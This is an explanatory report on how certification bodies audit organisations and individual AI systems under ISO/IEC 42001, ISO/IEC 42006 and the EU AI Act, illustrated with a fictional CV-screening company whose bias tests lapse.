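# How certification bodies assess AI systems for bias, misuse and weak human oversight

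## What an AI certificate covers and who issues it

A certification body is an independent organisation that audits companies or products against a published standard and issues a certificate to those that meet it. These bodies have long checked lifts, medical devices and information security, but their work on AI is recent. The first international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in late 2023, and the European Union's AI Act, which legally requires some checks on AI systems, entered into force in August 2024.

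An auditor of AI systems may have to assess accuracy, security and privacy, among other things. Three risks depend heavily on people and are hard to measure in a test: unfair treatment of some groups, harmful or unintended use by customers, and weak human oversight.

Penhallow, a fictional company of sixty people, sells CV-screening software. The software scores each job application from 0 to 100 and shows the employer's recruiter a ranked list. Penhallow's customers include employers in the EU and in New York City.

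### Bias, misuse and human oversight

To an auditor, bias means a systematic difference in how a system treats some people or groups compared with others. Some differences are justified, as when Penhallow's program ranks trained welders above untrained ones for a welding job. Auditors look for differences that put a group at an unfair disadvantage, above all a group that discrimination law protects. Suppose Penhallow trained its program on ten years of hiring decisions by an employer that rarely hired anyone who had taken time out of work. The program would learn to mark down gaps in a CV. Because more women than men take long parental leave, it would mark down women more often, even if no CV mentioned the applicant's sex. Bias can also arise outside hiring. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, gives the example of scoring tools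 for public permits and licences, where bias can shut certain groups out of public services.

Misuse is use outside the purpose that the supplier intended. Auditors concentrate on what the AI Act calls reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is misuse that one can expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. An employer might buy Penhallow's program to sort applicants and then use it on current staff to decide whom to dismiss, which Penhallow could reasonably be expected to foresee. A real and much more serious case is the "nudification" app, which turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude without that person's consent. An EU ban on such systems took effect on 2 December 2026, and it also covers some general image generators. Whatever the system's intended purpose, a provider breaks the law if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result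 of its system and it lacks adequate safeguards.

Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system. It can fail without anyone breaking a rule. A recruiter at one of Penhallow's customers might have 400 applications and one afternoon to review them. She opens the 20 that the system ranks highest and invites eight of those applicants to interview. She has an override button and the authority to use it, but the ranking alone decides the outcome for the 380 applicants she never looks at. Time pressure explains part of this, and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, may explain some of the rest. An auditor who reads only the written procedure will not detect the problem.

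### Who checks the checkers

The value of a certificate depends on three kinds of organisation. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), write the requirements but do not certify anyone against them. Certification bodies do that. Most are private companies, and two of the larger ones are BSI in Britain and DEKRA in Germany. National accreditation bodies assess whether certification bodies are competent and impartial, a formal check called accreditation.

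Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for the German accreditation body, DAkkS, describe how Europe accredits certifiers in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. Each country has a single accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that assesses private certifiers and continues to monitor them. It applies ISO/IEC 17021-1 to bodies that audit management systems, ISO/IEC 17065 to bodies that certify products, services and processes, and other standards to testing laboratories and inspection bodies. Each accreditation covers a specific activity, so a certifier accredited for information-security audits is not automatically accredited for AI.

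Accreditation is generally voluntary for firms that issue management-system certificates. An unaccredited firm can still audit Penhallow against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue a certificate, and a customer who receives a copy may not notice that the firm lacks accreditation.

### Three things that go by the name of certification

Sales material tends to blur an organisation's certificate, a product's certificate and compliance with the AI Act. They answer different questions.

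An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests to an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records the organisation uses to govern its AI. In a staged audit, the certification body examines how the organisation identifies risks and which controls it has adopted. A control is a specific measure to treat a risk, such as a bias test that every release must pass. In a statement of applicability, the organisation lists the controls it applies and those it leaves out, with reasons. If Penhallow holds the certificate, a customer has grounds to believe that it runs a procedure for testing bias, but does not learn how the current version of the program did in the test.

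A product certificate covers a particular system, often a particular version of it. The certifier checks the system's documentation, its test results or the system itself against stated requirements. If the developer retrains the model, the certifier may have to reassess the system.

In general, conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements, so both kinds of certification are examples of it. The AI Act uses the term more narrowly, for the procedure that a provider (roughly, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name) must complete before putting a high-risk system on the EU market. Often this procedure involves no outside body and produces no certificate.

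| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Product certificate | Conformity assessment under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The organisation's management of AI | One system or version | One high-risk system, plus the provider's quality management |
| Who checks | A certification body | A certification body | The provider itself or a notified body, depending on the system |
| Compulsory? | No | Usually not | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
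| What Penhallow could show a customer | A certificate for the company | A certificate for the program | Its own declaration that the program complies |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not fulfil a provider's duties under the Act. The European standards bodies wrote a separate standard for that purpose, EN 18286, on quality management for providers of AI systems. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) includes an account of how it corresponds to ISO/IEC 42001. A company that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should therefore have done some, but not all, of the work for EN 18286.

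### Who checks a system under the AI Act

Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment. A system is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and several other fields. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which existing EU product law already requires an outside check. Annex III systems are exempt if they do not materially influence decisions, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. Penhallow would struggle to qualify for this exemption, since its ranking largely determines whose CV a recruiter reads.

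Under Article 43 of the Act, providers in every Annex III field except biometrics assess their own systems. Jacobs and colleagues explain that these providers must follow an "internal control" procedure, in which no outside body takes part. Penhallow is one of these providers, so its own staff compare the program and its documentation with the Act's requirements and declare the result. Penhallow can also pay for a certificate, but the law does not require one.

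The legislators explained why they limited outside assessment, even for software that affects people's livelihoods, in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. DATUREX's *Recital 125* reprints it. They reasoned that professional certifiers' experience was in product safety and that stand-alone AI poses different kinds of risk. They called the limit appropriate "at least in an initial phase" of the Act's application and set no date for its end. On this reasoning, self-assessment reflects doubts about whether certifiers were ready, and a later legislature could change it.

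Biometric systems that identify people at a distance, infer their emotions or sort them by physical traits do need an outside check. A notified body, a certification body that an EU member state has designated to assess products under an EU law, examines the provider's quality management and the system's technical documentation. The provider can do the check itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements. Separate arrangements apply to systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities.

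AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, goes through the product's own assessment procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added. Jacobs and colleagues found two weaknesses in this arrangement. First, many product procedures include no audit of the manufacturer's quality management, which is central to the Act's own procedures. The 2026 amendments largely fix this, because the new Article 43(3) adds an assessment of quality management in every such case. The second weakness remains. A product counts as high-risk only if its sector's law already requires an outside check, so AI can make a product more dangerous without moving it into the stricter class. Their example is custom-made medical software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment where an error could kill the patient. Such software can be in the top risk class for medical devices and still need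 no outside assessment, so it is not high-risk under the AI Act.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council its decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026), and the regulation entered into force on 27 July. According to the law firm Cooley, the duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Machinery is no longer in the second group, and its AI requirements will come through the EU's machinery law instead.

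Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an Annex III system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the new duties only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. In theory, Penhallow could launch now and sell to private employers for years without an assessment if it left the design alone, but few software companies do that for so long.

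The European Parliament and the Council gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards were late, as were the national authorities and procedures for conformity assessment, and both problems persist.

The standards in question are harmonised standards. These are European standards that carry legal weight once the Commission has cited them in the EU's Official Journal: a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. The Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a set of these in May 2023. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard was EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as part of a broader suite. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC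 standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October.

Quality management has a harmonised standard, but as of late October those for risk management, bias and human oversight were still in development. Penhallow can now look up what European law expects of its quality procedures, but it has no equivalent text on how to measure bias or how to show that a recruiter's oversight works. The gap matters more for biometrics. Providers cannot fully apply an incomplete set of standards, so unless the rest arrive in time or the Commission issues its own specifications, every provider of biometric systems outside the special arrangements will need a notified body.

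There may be few certifiers to choose from. The Commission must publish a list of the bodies that member states have designated under the Act (European Commission, *Article 35*). In March 2026, DEKRA announced that the Dutch accreditation body had accredited it to assess biometric AI under the Act, which DEKRA described as the first such accreditation. BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from the same body that month. Accreditation is the preferred way for a certifier to prove its competence, but a member state must still designate the certifier. It is unclear how many bodies have been designated for AI.

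Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported a warning from the European association of medical-device certifiers that a shortage of bodies able to review AI could "massively hinder" the Act. National governments are partly to blame. They had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that run the system, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most of them behind schedule a week before the deadline. Germany's implementing law took effect only on 29 July 2026, when the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal network regulator, announced its new role as the market surveillance authority for AI.

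Under the Omnibus, a notified body that already assesses regulated products, such as medical devices, may temporarily assess the AI inside those products too. This applies only if its existing designation included a check against certain AI Act requirements for notified bodies. The body must also apply for designation under the AI Act itself by 28 January 2028.

### Why certifiers got a standard of their own

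Member states do not designate the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so a customer who wants assurance about the certifier has to rely on accreditation. For the first year and a half of ISO/IEC 42001, accreditation bodies had no AI-specific international standard for judging applicants. They had ISO/IEC 17021-1, whose general rules apply equally to an audit of a bakery's quality procedures and an audit of Penhallow.

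ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, fills that gap. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 with extra requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). The argument for it is that auditors need specialised knowledge of ethics, data quality and transparency in AI, and will reach inconsistent results without it. Certification bodies use the standard to organise their audits and decide who is qualified to conduct them. Accreditation bodies use it to assess the certification bodies.

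BSI (2025), the British standards body, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers whose levels of assessment differed radically. It reported that hundreds of UK firms were offering AI assurance and that many of these services came from companies that also develop AI. Qualified auditors were scarce. Demand looked strong. In a survey of 8,911 working professionals that BSI commissioned in February 2025, 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them.

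BSI benefits from warning about unchecked newcomers because it sells ISO/IEC 42001 certificates as well as publishing standards. It had already certified KPMG Australia, and it expected the large accountancy firms to enter the same market. BSI cited no example of a bad audit, but its point about developers is still sound, since a company that makes its money from AI has an interest in AI passing. ISO/IEC 42006 has limited power over such companies because it binds only certifiers that want accreditation. A firm that never applies can ignore the standard and go on selling certificates.

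## How an audit of an organisation's AI management runs

A large customer has asked Penhallow for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so Penhallow hires an accredited certification body to audit it. The auditors follow two standards, ISO/IEC 17021-1 and its AI supplement, ISO/IEC 42006. ISO sells both texts, but nearly all of their requirements also appear in the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist that India's accreditation board, NABCB, issued in April 2026. A certification body that wants NABCB's accreditation must show where its own procedures meet each clause.

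Under these rules, Penhallow has a two-stage initial audit, a surveillance audit in each of the next two years, and a recertification audit in the third year, before the certificate expires.

### Application and scope

In its application, Penhallow describes its sites, staff, processes, outsourced work and legal obligations, and names any consultant who helped build its management system. The certification body checks that it has people who understand this kind of AI and that nothing threatens its impartiality. It then accepts the application, or declines it and gives reasons. Before applying, a company can compare its practice with the standard on a form such as *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Gap Analysis* (2025), from the certification body ISOQAR. ISOQAR warns that a company can answer "yes" to every item and still not qualify.

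Penhallow must next decide which parts of the company the certificate will cover. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the scope can be as narrow as one department, and that a new company can get a certificate before it is fully operational if it can show that its procedures and governance are in place. An auditor of such a company has few records to look at.

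An audit with a narrow scope can miss problems. Suppose Penhallow proposed to certify its engineering team and leave out customer support. Recruiters and rejected applicants send their complaints to support, so the audit would miss the people most likely to have heard about bias. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certification body must make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. It must also check the boundary of the scope. If Penhallow runs its program on another company's servers, its risk assessment must cover that arrangement.

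Penhallow finalises the scope in its statement of applicability, where it has to account for each of the 38 reference controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. It can also add its own controls, and it adds a quarterly bias test and a monthly search of customer accounts for signs that an employer is scoring its current staff.

### How many days the audit takes

Certification bodies cannot simply pick the length of an audit. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 (a different annex from the list of controls) contains a table that converts a client's headcount and role into auditor days of eight hours each. JSA's *JIS Q 42006*, the Japanese Standards Association's draft translation, gives the table in full. Japan adopted the standard on 20 August 2026 without technical changes, as JSA's *JIS Q 42006:2026* (2026) records, and Europe may follow: CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026), a draft European edition, was open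 for comment until 10 October. These are some of the rows:

| People involved in the AI life cycle | AI producer | AI provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5.0 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 876–1,175 | 18.5 | 12.5 | 24.5 |
| 8,501–10,700 | 28.0 | 18.5 | 37.5 |

The headcount includes only people who work on the AI life cycle, from design and training to release and monitoring. Contract workers under the company's control count, and part-timers count in proportion to their hours. External service providers do not count under the standard, although a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, tells clients to include third-party vendors. Of Penhallow's 60 employees, 36 work full-time on the program. Four half-time contractors add the equivalent of two more, for a headcount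 of 38.

The starting audit time depends on the organisation's role as well as its headcount. isms.jp's *What is an AIMS?* explains that ISO/IEC 42001 sorts organisations into six roles and that one organisation can hold several. Penhallow is a producer because it designs and trains its software, and a provider because it sells that software as a service. Its starting figure is therefore 11.5 days. A certification body that treated it only as a producer would start from 8.5 days.

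The certification body then adjusts the figure for five things: the number of regulatory frameworks that apply, the number of AI systems, how many of those are high-risk or sensitive, the number of third-party contracts, and the number of controls beyond the standard list. An annex of guidance suggests how much to add for each. For Penhallow, which has one AI system and only three third-party contracts, the sum could look like this:

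| Item | Days |
|---|---|
| 38 people, several roles | 11.5 |
| One extra regulatory framework (New York City's as well as the EU's) | 1.0 |
| One high-risk system (guidance: 0.5 to 2.0) | 1.0 |
| Two extra controls, at 0.1 each | 0.2 |
| Total | 13.7 |

Two auditors could do this in about seven working days. They should normally spend at least 70% of the time, here about nine and a half auditor days, on the audit itself, either on site or remotely. The rest goes to planning and writing the report. The total excludes travel and any time needed to evaluate how the client corrects its failures.

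The day added for the high-risk system is open to dispute, because the guidance table adds time for each high-risk system but none of the standard's worked examples does. In one example, the audit of a five-person developer of high-risk medical image recognition grows from 6.5 days to 10.3 because of extra regulations, a complex second type of AI, third-party contracts and added controls, with no time added for the high risk itself. Another example is a company with sites in Australia and Spain that uses AI to track the hours and efficiency of 10,500 employees. Its purpose is classed as sensitive but the system is not classed as high-risk, and the audit takes 12 days. In Spain the system would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act, whose list of high-risk uses includes monitoring and evaluating workers' performance.

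A second method in the guidance scores the client's business and its AI systems and adjusts the starting figure by a percentage. NSAI, Ireland's national certification body, describes this kind of approach. Penhallow operates in a regulated field, has extra controls, runs a single high-risk system and partly depends on suppliers. Those scores add between 10% and 50%, bringing the total to roughly 12.7 to 17.3 days. Two certification bodies could therefore follow the same guidance and differ by more than four days, and the cheaper quotation will usually be for the shorter audit.

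Audit time grows far more slowly than headcount. A client with 10,000 people involved in the AI life cycle gets less than six times as many audit days as a client with ten, so auditors see a much smaller share of the work at a large company.

### Stage 1: the design

Stage 1 is mainly a document review. The auditors collect Penhallow's AI policy, risk assessment, impact assessments, statement of applicability and other required documents to understand how the system is meant to work. They also judge whether Penhallow is ready for the rest of the audit. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, another certification body, describes a visit that usually lasts two days and includes a review of the company's business and strategy with top management.

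At this point an auditor can find that a necessary control is missing from the documents. For example, Penhallow's risk assessment might identify the risk that employers will use the program to choose whom to dismiss, while its statement of applicability includes no control for that risk. The auditors report this as an area of concern, which could become a nonconformity at stage 2, and Penhallow gets time to deal with it. If the problems are serious, the certification body can postpone or cancel stage 2.

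### Stage 2: the practice

At stage 2 the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, they must at least interview people, observe processes and activities, and review documents and records. They may do more, but neither rulebook requires a test of the AI model. An auditor could ask to watch Penhallow's engineers run their bias test, or she could just read last quarter's report, and either would satisfy the rules.

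Auditors work from samples, whatever method they use. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires "appropriate sampling" but sets no minimum number of records. Suppose Penhallow has 200 customer contracts, and ten of them lack the clause that forbids scoring current staff. An auditor who reads fifteen contracts at random has a 45% chance of seeing none of the ten. At the closing meeting, the auditors must tell the client that they relied on a sample and that this introduces uncertainty. The audit report must include a similar disclaimer.

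Auditors can improve their chances of finding problems by choosing samples carefully, for instance by starting from a complaint or a recent release. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the audit team as a whole should be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

### Evidence on bias, misuse and oversight

An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 covers bias, misuse and weak human oversight through broader requirements, above all the impact assessment. No control in Annex A of the standard has "bias" or "human oversight" in its title. Clause 6.1.4 requires an organisation to determine how the deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse of its AI could affect individuals, groups and society. iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, a summary of the standard, lists fairness among the impacts to consider. Clause 8.4 requires the organisation to carry out these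 assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes.

| Risk | Main requirements in ISO/IEC 42001 | Evidence an auditor might sample at Penhallow |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Impacts on individuals and groups (A.5.4), verification and validation (A.6.2.4), data quality (A.7.4) and provenance (A.7.5) | Impact assessments, bias-test reports, notes on the source and gaps of the training data, release approvals |
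| Misuse | Foreseeable misuse (6.1.4), information for users (A.8.2), intended use (A.9.4), customers (A.10.4) | Use restrictions in contracts, the user manual, account searches, records of warnings to customers |
| Weak oversight | Roles (A.3.2), human resources (A.4.6), operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6), event logs (A.6.2.8), responsible use (A.9.2 and A.9.3) | Role descriptions, training records, logs of overrides, instructions for stopping the system |

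An impact assessment may offer little more than reassurance. To check how thorough it is, an auditor can compare it with ISO/IEC 42005, a guidance standard on the subject. The contents list of JSA's *JIS Q 42005* (2026), the Japanese edition, has sections on data, algorithms and models, the setting in which people will use the system, affected parties, reasonably foreseeable impacts, and measures to deal with harms and benefits. If Penhallow's assessment names employers as affected parties but leaves out applicants, the auditor has good reason to question it.

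An auditor assessing how an organisation manages bias would want its documents to show how it followed up the risks it identified. A risk in the impact assessment should lead to a test, the test to a report, and a poor result to a signed decision. Even a large number of test reports is weak evidence of control if nobody acted on them.

Much of the evidence on misuse concerns what Penhallow tells its customers and what it does when they ignore it. The auditor may ask to see the monthly account searches and pick one that raised an alarm, perhaps because an employer uploaded 300 CVs that all had its own company e-mail addresses. She then checks who contacted the employer, what the employer answered, and whether Penhallow closed the account.

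Evidence on human oversight is the hardest to get, because the people who oversee the program mostly work for Penhallow's customers. The auditor can read the manual that tells recruiters how to override a ranking, check that Penhallow trained them and, if Penhallow keeps the logs, count how often they used the override. But she cannot observe a recruiter working through 400 applications in an afternoon, because the recruiter works for another company, outside the scope of the audit. That company could apply for its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a user of AI, and auditors could then observe its recruiters at work, but Penhallow cannot make it apply.

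Penhallow might also try to exclude some of the standard's controls on oversight. The A.9 controls cover an organisation's own use of AI, and the guidance on them recommends human reviewers with the authority to override the system. Penhallow could argue in its statement of applicability that these controls do not apply to it because it is a supplier, and the auditor would have to decide whether to accept that. The argument is weaker for the control on operation and monitoring, which is plainly a supplier's concern. NIST, the US standards institute, matches the guidance on that control to the safe phasing-out of AI systems in its own risk framework, so an auditor could reasonably ask how Penhallow would withdraw a version that turned out to be biased.

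### Two missing bias tests

Penhallow's risk assessment records that the program may mark women down for gaps in their CVs. In response, Penhallow's data science team must compare men's and women's scores every quarter and file a report. The AI policy includes this commitment, and the statement of applicability lists the comparison as a control.

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require a bias test every quarter, but Penhallow has to run one because auditors check clients against their own processes and documentation as well as the standard. Had Penhallow promised one test a year, it could have run fewer tests and still complied. Auditors must also check that the client has identified the controls its risks call for, which somewhat limits how little a client can promise. But the standard doesn't say how often to test, so whether a yearly test is enough for a hiring program is a matter of judgement.

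At stage 2 the auditor asks for the reports from the last eight quarters. Penhallow produces all but the two most recent. If the auditor had asked for only three of the eight, chosen at random, there would have been a 36% chance that neither missing report was among them.

She finds from the release records that Penhallow put a retrained model into service at the start of the seventh quarter, so no quarterly test has covered the version that customers now use. In an interview, the head of data science tells her that the employer's only specialist in bias testing moved to another team and nobody took over the job. The minutes of the latest management review do not mention the tests. Penhallow's internal auditors had looked at bias testing three months earlier and marked it as "in place", based on a report from the fifth quarter.

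The auditor must now record a nonconformity against a specific requirement and set out the evidence in detail. She can cite Penhallow's policy and clause 8.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an organisation to put its controls into practice and keep enough records to show that it did. She may not soften the finding by calling it an "opportunity for improvement", and she may not suggest its cause or solution. If she and Penhallow cannot agree on the finding, she records the disagreement and refers it to the certification body.

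She also has to grade the nonconformity. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1 it is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. The stronger case is for a major grade, because the control stopped working just when a new model made it most necessary, and neither the internal audit nor the management review found the lapse. Penhallow could argue for a minor grade because it ran six of the eight tests and the lapse began with one person's change of job. A minor grade would have been reasonable if the two gaps had been a year apart, with no new release and a successful test after each. Another auditor might still grade it differently, because the definition leaves a good deal to judgement.

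For a minor nonconformity, the certification body only has to review and accept Penhallow's plan to fix it before granting the certificate. For a major one, it must also verify that Penhallow has carried out the plan. If it cannot do so within six months of the last day of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2 before recommending certification.

Penhallow has to fix both the immediate failure and its cause. As a correction, it runs the missing test on the current model. After analysing the cause, it takes two corrective actions, training a second person to run the test and changing its release software so that nobody can ship a new model without a recent bias report. The auditor reads the new report, checks the release settings and looks at the record of one release that has gone through the new procedure.

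If the late test shows that women score noticeably lower than men, that result alone does not prevent certification, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum difference between groups. It counts against Penhallow if the difference exceeds a limit the company set for itself, or if the company files the report and does nothing. The auditor would therefore ask which limit Penhallow had chosen, who saw the result, and what they decided.

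### The decision and the certificate

The auditors recommend whether to certify the organisation, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certification body to give the decision to people who did not take part in the audit. These decision-makers receive the audit report, the auditors' recommendation, and comments on the nonconformities and any corrections. This separation guards against an auditor who has become too friendly with the client or has drawn a conclusion that the evidence does not support. It is less useful against a poor sample, because the decision-makers mostly see what the auditors chose to collect.

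If the decision is to certify, Penhallow receives a certificate valid for up to three years. The certificate lists the certification body, the standard, the activities and sites in scope, and the version of the statement of applicability that the decision was based on. It must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

Penhallow may therefore announce on its website that its AI management system is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, and name the certification body. It may not put the certification mark on the screen where recruiters see the ranking, or advertise its program as "certified fair". If it does either, the certification body must act, and can demand a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, or go to court. The certificate also doesn't show that Penhallow obeys the law. The auditors assess whether the management system can ensure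 that the company meets its legal duties, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 notes that such an audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) explains that a product certification scheme may use an organisation's AI management certificate to avoid checking the same things twice. The product certifier would then add its own requirements for the program itself.

A customer who receives Penhallow's certificate should first read the scope and then ask for the version of the statement of applicability that the certificate names. On request, the certification body must confirm whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, except in rare cases such as a security risk. The body will not normally share the audit report, so the customer may never learn that Penhallow had let its bias tests lapse.

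### Surveillance and recertification

The first surveillance audit must take place within twelve months of the decision. It should take about a third of the initial audit time, or roughly four and a half days for Penhallow. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* gives a typical range of two to five days or more. It also says that auditors often sample the controls at this stage, whereas the initial audit covers every Annex A control in scope. Every surveillance audit must cover earlier nonconformities, complaints, internal audits, changes to the system and the client's use of the certification mark, among other subjects. The auditor would therefore return to Penhallow's bias tests, but might not look at its customer contracts.

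The lead auditor's positive conclusion is enough to keep Penhallow's certificate in force unless the audit finds a major nonconformity. In that case, people outside the audit team decide whether Penhallow may keep it.

Developers who retrain an AI system every few months can change it several times between annual audits. Certified companies must report without delay anything that may affect their management system's ability to meet the standard, such as a new owner, the loss of key technical staff or a major change in their processes. The listed examples do not include retraining a model. For high-risk or sensitive AI, ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certification body to agree extra surveillance with the client, based on measures that would reveal a relevant change. Under JSA's text, the two parties choose the measures. Penhallow and its certification body could agree, for example, that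 every retraining or every failed bias test triggers a notice. The certification body would then have to decide whether to look more closely.

The certification body may also send auditors back early, at short notice or unannounced, to investigate a complaint. It must suspend the certificate if the management system has failed persistently or seriously, or if the client refuses the required audits. Suspensions usually last no more than six months. If the client has not solved the problem by then, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces the certificate's scope.

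In the third year the auditors examine the whole management system again. They should spend at least two-thirds of the time an initial audit would take, about nine days if Penhallow has not changed much. They consider how the system performed over the full cycle and may repeat stage 1 if the company or the law has changed significantly, which is likely for a supplier whose AI Act duties begin in December 2027. Penhallow must correct any major nonconformity, and the certification body must verify the correction, before the old certificate expires. If they miss that date, the certificate lapses. They then have six months to finish the outstanding work, after which Penhallow must repeat at least stage 2 if the work is not complete.

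## How an individual AI system is examined

Penhallow now holds its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but one customer, a hospital group, also wants to know whether the program itself treats applicants fairly. To find out, an examiner has to look at the program's documentation, its data and its behaviour.

The examiner must first decide what belongs to the system. Penhallow's model produces the score, but separate software extracts the text from each CV, and a screen presents the ranked list. If the extraction software garbles a two-column CV, even a fair model will give that applicant a low score. Many published measures would miss the fault because they apply to the model alone. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which more than 57% of responsible-AI measures targeted the model and only 3% the full system. The paper also reviewed 58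 documents on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. About two-thirds of these proposed a method instead of applying an existing one, so examiners have few worked examples of testing a whole system.

### The Annex VII procedure

Annex VII of the AI Act sets out how a notified body examines a high-risk system. Penhallow may currently assess its own program, but Article 43 lets the Commission extend Annex VII from biometrics to other fields, including hiring, without a new law. The Commission must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. In a December 2025 guide, Spain's supervisory agency for AI reprints the annex and explains the steps (AESIA, 2025). Suppose that Penhallow contracts a certification body to follow the same steps, to satisfy the hospital group.

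The provider makes two applications, one for its quality management, which lists every AI system it covers, and one for the individual system. In both, the provider declares that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, so it cannot apply to several and keep the most favourable answer. The notified body assesses the quality management much as the auditors in the previous section did, then examines the individual system.

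The examination starts with the technical documentation, in which the provider describes the system's purpose, design, data, testing and oversight measures. Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, the certification body also gets full access to the data sets used to train, tune and test the system, remotely if necessary. At Penhallow, the examiner could go through the ten years of hiring decisions and count how many people with long career gaps the employer had hired. If the documentation described that data as "representative", the count would show whether this was true.

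If the documents and data leave doubts, the body may require more evidence or further tests. For example, if Penhallow tested its program only on English CVs but the hospital group also recruits in France, the body could require a test on French CVs. A notified body that is not satisfied with the provider's tests must carry out adequate tests itself, a duty that auditors under ISO/IEC 42001 do not have.

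The notified body can request access to the trained model and its parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking compliance and found them insufficient. It must give reasons for the request, and its access is subject to the law on trade secrets and intellectual property. An examiner can learn a good deal without the parameters, for example by feeding in CVs and reading the scores. But if women score lower and nobody can work out why, the parameters may help to trace the cause. The rule protects the provider's most valuable property, although it means the examiner has to justify access to parameters she has not yet seen.

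If the system meets the Act's requirements, the body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". If not, it refuses the certificate and gives detailed reasons. When the training data is at fault, the body must explain what was wrong with it, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

After certification, the provider must report any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. However, if a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the provider planned in advance and documented at the first assessment do not trigger a new one. The body also audits the provider periodically and may run more tests on certified systems. Annex VII does not fix an interval for these audits. AESIA compares them with those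 for medical devices, where notified bodies make yearly follow-up audits and unannounced visits and review the certification every five years.

Annex VII gives an examiner considerable powers to obtain evidence, but neither it nor the rest of the Act sets a figure for how accurate a system must be or how large a difference between groups the examiner may accept.

### Assessment catalogues

Researchers and certification companies have written catalogues that help examiners turn general aims such as fairness into specific checks. These are long, structured questionnaires that an assessor works through for one system. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, is a well-known public example. It is a translation of a German edition from July 2021, so its content predates the final AI Act.

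Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, tested the certification catalogue on RIOT, an art installation shown in New York in 2018. The researchers, based in Graz, had access to the installation only on paper.

A visitor to RIOT watches a film of a riot while a webcam films her face, and the plot changes with the emotion the AI detects. The examiners worked from RIOT's published code, articles and videos.

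The assessor begins by describing the system, its boundary and its life cycle. Next comes the protection-needs analysis, which rates how much harm the system could do in each of six dimensions. Fraunhofer IAIS (2023) has put the dimensions as plain questions, which appear here with the ratings that the Graz researchers gave the installation:

| Dimension | Question | Rating for RIOT |
|---|---|---|
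| Fairness | Is the system free of discrimination? | Medium |
| Autonomy and control | Is its degree of autonomy appropriate? | Medium |
| Transparency | Can people understand how it works and decides? | Low |
| Reliability | Does it work reliably? | Medium |
| Safety and security | Is it protected against attacks, accidents and errors? | Low |
| Data protection | Does it protect sensitive information? | Medium |

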